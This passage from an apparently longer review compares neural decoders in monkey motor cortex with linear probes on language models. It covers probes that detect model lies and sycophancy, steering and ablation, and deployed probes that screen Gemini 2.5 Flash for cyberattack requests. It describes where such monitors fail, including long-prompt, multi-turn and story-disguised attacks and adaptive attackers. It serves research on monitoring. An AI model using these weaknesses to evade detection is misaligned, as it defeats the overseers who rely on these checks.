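*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case of the second kind. In its training data, the true answer always matched the answer the prompt prescribed, so neither that data nor further examples of the same kind could show which of the two a probe had learned. When the two answers differed, a truth probe could fail even though the truth was still linearly recoverable from the activations.

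### Lies on new topics and in new settings

Deception correlates with more other variables than truth does. A lie is usually a false statement, and in a training set it often also follows an instruction to lie, uses a particular template or comes from a role-played villain.

*Rift* (2026) trained a logistic regression probe to detect lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. Whether the probe was trained on geography, science or history, it separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two subjects (AUROC 1.0). But the lies shared a template in all three subjects, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template. Testing the probe on a new subject cannot rule this out, because it only shows whether the probe depends on the subject, not on the template or anything else that stayed the same.

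Other researchers vary why the model lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) extends this design by training probes on each kind of deception and testing them on the other. A probe that detects only an instruction to lie should fail on spontaneous deception.

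*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares many such transfers in Llama-3.3-70B. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they did not detect sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear, or "expectation-inverted" lies. The latter name suggests situations in which the listener expects falsehoods, so a true statement can deceive. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its output would give 0.72, so the probe carried information about truth, but with the wrong sign.

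Probes also transferred between sycophancy and the five types of truth much better in base models than in the chat assistants trained from them. Further training of a model can therefore make a probe less general, even if the probe's own training data stay the same.

### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

People who build these probes often reply that the failures come from narrow training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on role-played characters who contradict the facts, supports part of this reply. All eight are linear, and they differ most in their mix of training data.

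*Telling FIBS* follows this strategy with 163,016 transcripts. In some, models lie in deception games. In others, they lie when the system prompt or the user instructs or pressures them to. In a third group, an assistant behaves disreputably throughout a long conversation before giving its final answer. For these groups, the researchers also included answers that the model had not written. Otherwise a probe might have learned to recognise the model's own writing, a shortcut similar to the one in the AxBench training passages. The paper acknowledges that most of the settings are still simple or unrealistic.

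The best evidence for the reply comes from a probe that *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained on all its kinds of data together. This probe did well on every dataset, including those where the narrower probes had failed. The paper concludes that general truth directions exist, and that poor transfer between pairs of datasets does not rule them out.

That conclusion is correct if a "truth direction" is any set of weights that works on all the datasets, but it does not show that the model uses one shared representation of truth. Suppose unit 1 is +1 for true statements about geography and −1 for false ones, while unit 2 does the same for statements about people's motives. Each unit stays at 0 for the other subject. A probe trained on geography has weights of (1, 0) and performs at chance on motives. A probe trained on both has weights of (1, 1) and classifies both perfectly, although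 no unit represents truth for both subjects. If truth about a third subject is stored in unit 3, the combined probe performs at chance on that subject.

With thousands of units, a probe can combine many such separate signals. Training on varied data can also lead it to a signal that works across subjects. If unit 1 follows truth in one subject and falsehood in another, while unit 2 follows truth in both, training on both subjects moves the weight to unit 2. To find out whether a probe has combined separate signals or found a shared one, researchers have to train it on all but one kind of deception and test it on the kind they left out. Even then, the result applies only to kinds of deception that resemble those in the collection.

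*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues instead for probes that target particular types of deception. It trains probes on small sets of true and false statements and evaluates them on ten deception datasets. One comparison reports the best probe's score on each dataset, which is an upper limit for targeted probes rather than the score a user should expect. If twelve equally good probes had measured scores that scattered independently by 0.03, the best one would look about 0.05 better than it was. Using targeted probes also requires knowing in advance which type of deception to expect.

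### Labels that depend on judgment

Researchers in the motor cortex dispute agreed on which way the monkey's hand had moved. They could measure its path, the load and the power at each joint, and they knew from mechanics how these quantities were related. Todorov could therefore calculate when the predictions of a muscle code and a direction code would differ.

There is no comparable measurement of deception. By most definitions, a speaker deceives by saying something false or misleading, knowing that it is, and intending the listener to believe it. For a language model, a researcher can check the first condition fairly easily but has to infer the other two from behaviour.

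*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply as a lie only if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly, which excludes mistakes that come from ignorance. The probe doesn't receive the system prompt, so it can't read the instruction directly. But nearly all the wrong answers in such a dataset will be lies, so a probe for false replies could score almost as well as a probe for deception. The paper therefore also tests its probes on other types of lie.

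*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* notes that some developers present their probes as deception detectors although the training labels effectively mark lies. The difference matters in role-play, where a model playing a character who believes the Earth is flat can make false statements without deceiving a user who asked for the character.

Suppose a test set contains 80 deliberate lies, 20 false statements made in role-play and 100 honest answers, and a probe flags all 100 false statements and only those. If role-play counts as deception, the probe is perfect. If it doesn't, the probe wrongly flags 20 of the 120 non-deceptive replies, or 17%. The scores differ only because the definition of "deceptive" changed, while the activations and the probe stayed the same.

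## Interventions and use in operation

A brain-computer interface decodes a movement from neurons as they fire, and a cursor or robotic arm carries it out. Success then depends on whether the subject can reach the target, not on how closely the decoder's estimates match a recorded movement. The subject also sees the result and can adjust. Researchers call this closed-loop decoding, as opposed to the open-loop decoding of stored recordings.

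### From a cursor to a robotic arm

In *Direct cortical control of 3D neuroprosthetic devices* (Taylor, Tillery and Schwartz, 2002), two monkeys moved a cursor to targets in a virtual three-dimensional space. A population vector computed from about 18 neurons controlled the cursor, and the monkeys hit 49% of the targets. When the researchers decoded activity recorded during ordinary hand movements, without showing the monkeys the result, 27% of the decoded paths hit the target.

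A paralysed patient cannot make the arm movements that researchers normally use to measure preferred directions. Taylor and colleagues therefore also tested a decoder in monkeys that starts with random preferred directions and refines them using the difference between where the cursor was and where it should have been. The neurons' tuning changed under brain control, and because the decoder tracked these changes, the team needed far fewer neurons than they had expected. Daily practice improved both the monkeys' accuracy and the neurons' directional tuning.

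Velliste, Perel and colleagues (2008), in *Cortical control of a prosthetic arm for self-feeding*, used a population vector to drive a robotic arm. The vector had four dimensions, three for the hand's velocity and one for opening and closing a gripper, and the decoder updated it every 30 milliseconds. Two monkeys, with their own arms restrained, used the robot to bring pieces of food to their mouths. The gripper had to close within about 5–10 mm of the food's centre. One monkey succeeded in 61% of 298 attempts, with 116 recorded units in the session shown in the paper. The other succeeded in 78% of 1,064 attempts at an easier version of the task, typically with 15 to 25 units.

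The monkeys' corrections contributed to this success. The robot's speed on the way to the food had several small peaks, which suggests repeated adjustments. Movements took three to five seconds, compared with one or two for natural movements. When the researchers moved a piece of food at the last moment, one monkey steered the arm around it on a curved path to avoid knocking it down. When food fell from the gripper, the monkey stopped the arm at once.

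### Nine decoders offline, three in use

Koyama and colleagues measured how much feedback changes the ranking of decoders. For the offline comparison, a monkey moved a cursor by hand to eight targets at the corners of a virtual cube. The researchers fitted nine decoders to 16 movements and tested them on 88 others. These are the errors of four of the decoders, as squared errors in velocity, in hundredths of (m/s)²:

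| Decoder | 66 neurons | 30 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Population vector | 2.33 | 3.78 |
| Optimal linear estimator | 1.46 | 2.22 |
| Kalman filter | 1.02 | 1.39 |
| Kalman-like filter with narrower tuning and noise that grows with the firing rate | 1.01 | 1.32 |

The optimal linear estimator's correction for unevenly distributed preferred directions cut the population vector's error by 37%. The Kalman filter cut it by another 30% through better smoothing. The population vector and the optimal linear estimator average each neuron's spikes over five consecutive 33-millisecond intervals, while the Kalman filter assumes that velocity changes gradually and combines each new estimate with the previous one. Changing the assumptions about tuning curves and noise made much less difference.

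The same monkey then controlled a cursor on a flat surface with three of the decoders, two per session, over 22 sessions. The population vector and the optimal linear estimator now performed about equally well, with paths of similar length and variability, though the population vector reached the targets slightly sooner. The fourth decoder in the table still did better than both, with paths about 10% shorter and less variable. Koyama and colleagues attribute its advantage to smoothing, since its other assumptions had mattered little offline. The fourth decoder also used more neurons, 35 to 45 compared with 29 to 40 for the population vector and 29 to 32 for the optimal linear estimator, which may have helped.

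They conclude that a subject can compensate for a decoder's bias but probably not for its noise. A bias is the same every time, so the subject can learn it.

### Re-aiming

Chase and colleagues model this learning with a single matrix. Suppose the monkey intends a movement M. The neurons' rates change by BM, where each row of B is a neuron's preferred direction, and a decoder with weights D turns this change into a cursor velocity:

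V = DBM

The matrix DB converts the direction in which the monkey aims into the direction in which the cursor goes. In open loop, the model assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target G, so the cursor moves along DBG. In closed loop, it assumes that the monkey has learned how the cursor responds and aims along

M = (DB)⁻¹G

scaled to a length of one. The cursor then moves straight towards the target.

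For the population vector, D is B′ and the monkey's correction is (B′B)⁻¹, the same matrix that the optimal linear estimator uses. The estimator applies it after the neurons fire, whereas the monkey applies it beforehand by aiming somewhere other than the target.

In the earlier example of two neurons that prefer 0° and 45°, an attempt to move the cursor up sent it towards 45°. Multiplying the upward target, (0, 1), by the inverse of DB gives (−1, 3), so the monkey should aim at about 108°. The cursor then goes straight up, but at only 0.32 times the intended speed. Its speed varies as much across directions as before, because the model lets the monkey change the direction of its aim but not the strength. Re-aiming also works only if DB has an inverse. If both neurons preferred 0°, DB would have no inverse, and no aim would move the cursor up.

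Chase and colleagues tested the model with one monkey, which used a population vector and an optimal linear estimator in turn. They typically switched decoders after 20 successful movements to each of eight targets. In the session with the clearest bias, both decoders used the same 30 neurons. The monkey hit every target, and its paths were fairly straight with either decoder.

Offline decoding showed, however, that the monkey produced different neural activity for the same target depending on the decoder, as the re-aiming model predicts. When the researchers decoded activity from population-vector control with the optimal linear estimator, the paths were skewed towards one axis. Decoding activity from the estimator's sessions with the population vector skewed the paths towards the perpendicular axis. The monkey did not even out the cursor's speed, but the task gave it no particular reason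 to.

More sophisticated decoders did no better than the population vector, and some did worse. A version of the estimator that gave noisier neurons less weight produced more variable paths, with a standard deviation of 7.9 mm compared with 5.5 mm for the population vector. In another session, the plain estimator and the population vector were about equal, at 5.0 and 5.2 mm. With a version that also corrected for noise correlations, the monkey gave up after a few attempts. In simulations, that version needed about 80 rounds of eight targets before its paths became less variable than those of the other decoders, and the experiments used at most five rounds. Probes that use an estimated covariance matrix have the same difficulty with small samples.

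If a monkey re-aims, neurons that have no connection to the cursor should change too. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* reports that unconnected neurons in motor and premotor cortex carried the same corrections as the neurons that drove the cursor, which supports this prediction. In *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, 25 of 26 neurons that drove a cursor had different preferred directions under brain control than when the monkey used a joystick. In one session, 72% of the unconnected neurons in motor cortex also had different preferred directions.

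Such shifts do not by themselves show learning. *Shifts in Estimated Preferred Directions During Simulated BMI Experiments With No Adaptation* (Benyamini and Zacksenhouse, 2021) reproduced them in simulated neurons that never changed. The simulated neurons encode the brain's estimate of the cursor's state and the commands for correcting it, and a new decoder changes how those quantities relate to the cursor's movement. The skewed offline paths are better evidence of re-aiming, because they have the pattern the monkey would need to cancel each decoder's bias.

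### The limits of the monkey's learning

Experiments with three monkeys tested how much of this kind of learning can happen in one to two hours. The researchers reduced the recorded activity to ten weighted sums that captured most of the neurons' shared variation, and used a linear map to convert these sums into the cursor's velocity. Once a monkey could control the cursor well, they changed the map. In one session, the average time to reach a target then rose from 0.88 to 3.73 seconds, and the success rate fell from 100% to 18%. After several hundred trials, the monkey again reached every target, but still took an average of 1.88 seconds.

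Across 48 sessions, the monkeys mostly reused activity patterns from before the change and assigned them to different movements, rather than learning new ones. New patterns within the neurons' physiological limits would have allowed much faster movements. Earlier experiments had found that monkeys have even more trouble with maps that require activity outside the usual ten dimensions.

Correcting the direction of a population vector is easy by comparison, because the monkey can use patterns it already produces for other directions. Speeding up the cursor along its slow axis could require stronger patterns than the monkey normally produces. This may be another reason the monkey in Chase and colleagues' experiment corrected direction but not speed.

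Monkeys can learn to control a cursor through a decoder that researchers have deliberately made wrong, which also weakens the "acid test" that Georgopoulos and Carpenter proposed. Successful control of a robotic arm shows that motor cortex activity carries enough information and that the monkey can vary it at will, but it doesn't show that the decoder uses the brain's own code.

### Why probes do not get this help

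A language model in use has fixed weights and normally does not receive the probe's output, so it does not adjust its activations to compensate for the probe's errors. A mean-difference probe for French that mistakes an English recipe for a French novel will repeat the mistake every time the model processes that recipe. The monkeys' success with a biased decoder is therefore no reason to expect a biased probe to work well. The offline results are a closer comparison. In those results, the population vector's error was 60% larger than the optimal linear estimator's.

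Developers can also change the network itself, and training it against a probe may change its activations so that the probe no longer works.

Probing a network with fixed weights is easier in one respect than decoding motor cortex, because the network does not drift over time. *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* analyses 73 sessions over five years in which a man controlled a cursor through a linear decoder. The signals from his motor cortex drifted, so the decoder had to be recalibrated.

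### Changing the activity

A decoder can work well in closed loop even if motor cortex does not use the decoded variable to move the monkey's own arm. To test whether motor cortex uses that variable, a researcher has to change the neural activity and see how the movement changes.

Electrical stimulation of motor cortex makes muscles contract, and damage to it can weaken or paralyse part of the body, so the area helps control movement. But an electrode excites whichever neurons and nerve fibres are near its tip, so a researcher cannot use one to add β₁, the pattern for a rightward movement, which raises the rates of some neurons across the population and lowers those of others. Inactivating a patch of cortex isn't selective either, because it removes everything those neurons contribute. The leech experiments came closer to testing the vector sum, because researchers could stimulate chosen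 neurons together.

In a network, a researcher can add exactly the pattern they want to the activations. Steering replaces the activations h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the change. Ablation either removes the component along v, by replacing h with h − (v·h)v when v has a length of one, or sets selected units to zero. The researcher can then run the same text through the network with and without the change, so any difference in the output comes from the intervention.

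Wu and colleagues also steered the 17 language models in which they had searched for number-tuned neurons. For each of 24 concepts, such as Paris, they subtracted the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. They added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it read an unrelated prompt, then measured how much more likely words about Paris became relative to words about Tokyo, its matched concept. They also required the Tokyo direction to have the opposite effect and random directions to have neither effect.

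Steering worked in every model and produced fluent text, in which the subject of a neutral story turned towards the Eiffel Tower. Fixing the activation of the single neuron most selective for a concept did not produce the concept and only made the output worse. This supports the population view, but the researchers chose those neurons for how well they responded to a concept, not for their effect on the output.

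With a simple procedure, steering also seemed to work better in larger models. Wu and colleagues traced this trend to a combination of three choices:

- They added each direction at a fixed numerical strength, although activations differ in size between models. Across the Qwen3 models, the push varied from 12% to 27% of the length of the activation vector, with no clear relation to model size.
- They measured only the probability of the first target token, not the contrast with a matched concept.
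- They used the same relative layer and strength for every model.

Correcting any one of these removed the trend. With all three corrected, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes both no trend and a moderate increase. The effect also varies with the strength of the push, growing at first and then declining as stronger pushes disrupt the model's output.

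The ablation experiments set neurons identified as specific to Chinese or English to zero, and the results depended on how the neurons were chosen. When neurons were ranked by their estimated effect on the model's predictions, removing the Chinese ones hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English ones hurt English more in only five. When neurons were ranked by how differently they responded to the two languages, removing each language's neurons hurt that language more in seven of the nine models tested. A neuron's response to a language is therefore an unreliable guide to its importance for processing that language, just as a motor cortex neuron's preferred direction can differ from the direction in which it drives the limb.

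Steering and ablation also test different things. If adding a direction (steering) changes the output, later layers can respond to that direction, but they might not rely on it when processing ordinary text. If removing the direction (ablation) has no effect, the model may have the same information elsewhere. The evidence that the model uses a direction is stronger when both interventions change the output than when only one does.

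### Reading directions and writing directions

Suppose a later layer computes u·h, a weighted sum of the activations h. Adding a vector δ to h changes this sum by u·δ. The effect therefore depends on u, and fitting a probe to labels does not determine u.

The earlier pair of units with correlated noise shows how much this can matter. The mean difference was (1, 0), while the best probe had weights of (1, −0.8), which used the second unit to cancel noise. These are the effects of pushing along each direction, with both pushes scaled to a length of one:

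| What the later layer reads | Push along the mean difference | Push along the probe weights |
|---|---|---|
| First unit only, u = (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Sum of both units, u = (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Same weights as the probe, u = (1, −0.8) | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Pushing activations along the probe weights works better than pushing them along the mean difference only if the later layer cancels noise in the same way as the probe. It is also more likely to disrupt the network, because the two units normally rise and fall together and this push moves them in opposite directions. Relative to the units' natural variation, including their correlation, it is a shift of 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for the mean difference. The mean difference copies the average change that occurs when the concept is present, so later layers have already learned to handle something like it.

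*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) shows that a direction written into a transformer's activations can have little effect on the output unless a later layer reads it. When the researchers wrote a direction into layer 8, the probability of an unrelated target token rose by a factor of only 1.1. A unit they added at layer 10 to read that direction and promote the token had no effect by itself. Together, the two changes raised the probability by a factor of 3.5.

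Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best reading and writing directions in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where Δ is the mean difference and Σ the noise covariance. A small λ gives a probe that corrects strongly for shared noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They compared the steering effects at equal side effects, measured by how much each push changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences. Otherwise, a direction could appear to steer better just because it disturbed the model more.

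For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. In AxBench, by contrast, the two were practically equal. Steering worked best along directions closer to the mean difference in all three models. The order was the same in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. Most of that advantage came from using different kinds of text for probing and steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts, the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third.

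Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions between models, which requires different rules for probes and steering. Suppose a matrix K converts model A's activations into model B's, and a matrix L converts B's back into A's. A steering push δ in A becomes Kδ in B. A probe trained on A with weights w has to score B's activations after L has converted them, so its weights in B are L′w. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the AUROC above chance that B's own probes achieved. The transferred mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect, and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of this loss may come from the conversion matrices, which were fitted to neutral text.

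In another experiment, the researchers pushed the models towards "unknown" while the models answered factual questions. The share of questions the models declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points among those they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2 to 5 points among those they had consistently answered wrongly. It also rose by 1 to 7 points among those they had answered correctly. For this concept, the probe direction steered about as well as the mean difference in two of the three models, so probe directions can sometimes be suitable for steering, but each needs to be tested.

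### Probes on deployed models

A monitor only has to read activations, so it can use the probe direction that reads best even if that direction steers badly. The main difficulty is that real prompts differ from the training data. Kramár and colleagues tested this with Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes without long prompts, because training on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much.

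The table compares some of their probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify the requests. The disguised attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as part of a story.

| Classifier | Harmless short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
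| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe with short windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

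The plain linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averaged scores over all the tokens. If 900 of 900,000 tokens belong to a harmful request and each scores 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.01.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed in 2025 to take the highest running average instead. This method finds the harmful passage but produces many false alarms, because a long prompt gives the probe hundreds of thousands of chances to make a mistake. Even if the probability of a false alarm were one in a million at each of 900,000 positions, and the positions were independent, 59% of harmless prompts would set off the probe. In tests, it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

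The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests adds several steps to a linear readout. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations. Ten attention heads then assign each token a score and a weight, and the probe takes a weighted average of the scores within windows of ten tokens. The highest window average determines the result. The probe therefore smooths over neighbouring tokens, much as the cursor decoders smoothed over time, without averaging a short passage with the rest of the prompt. It missed 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

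Training each design from 100 random starting points and keeping the version that did best on validation data helped much less than changing the design. It reduced weighted error by a median of 0.003, whereas switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design reduced the error from 0.064 to 0.025.

False alarms matter especially because attacks are rare. If a million short prompts included 100 attacks, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, so only 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues therefore counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

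The probe clears prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores and passes the uncertain ones to Gemini, a larger model. The probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Together, the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, with the probe passing on fewer than 10% of the prompts. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the reduction in error.

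The selected probe missed 42% of disguised attacks, twice as many as the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the model that wrote them had no feedback from the probe. Real attackers can retry failed requests and learn from the system's responses, as the monkey learns from its cursor, but they use what they learn to exploit the decoder's errors rather than correct them. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt in this way.
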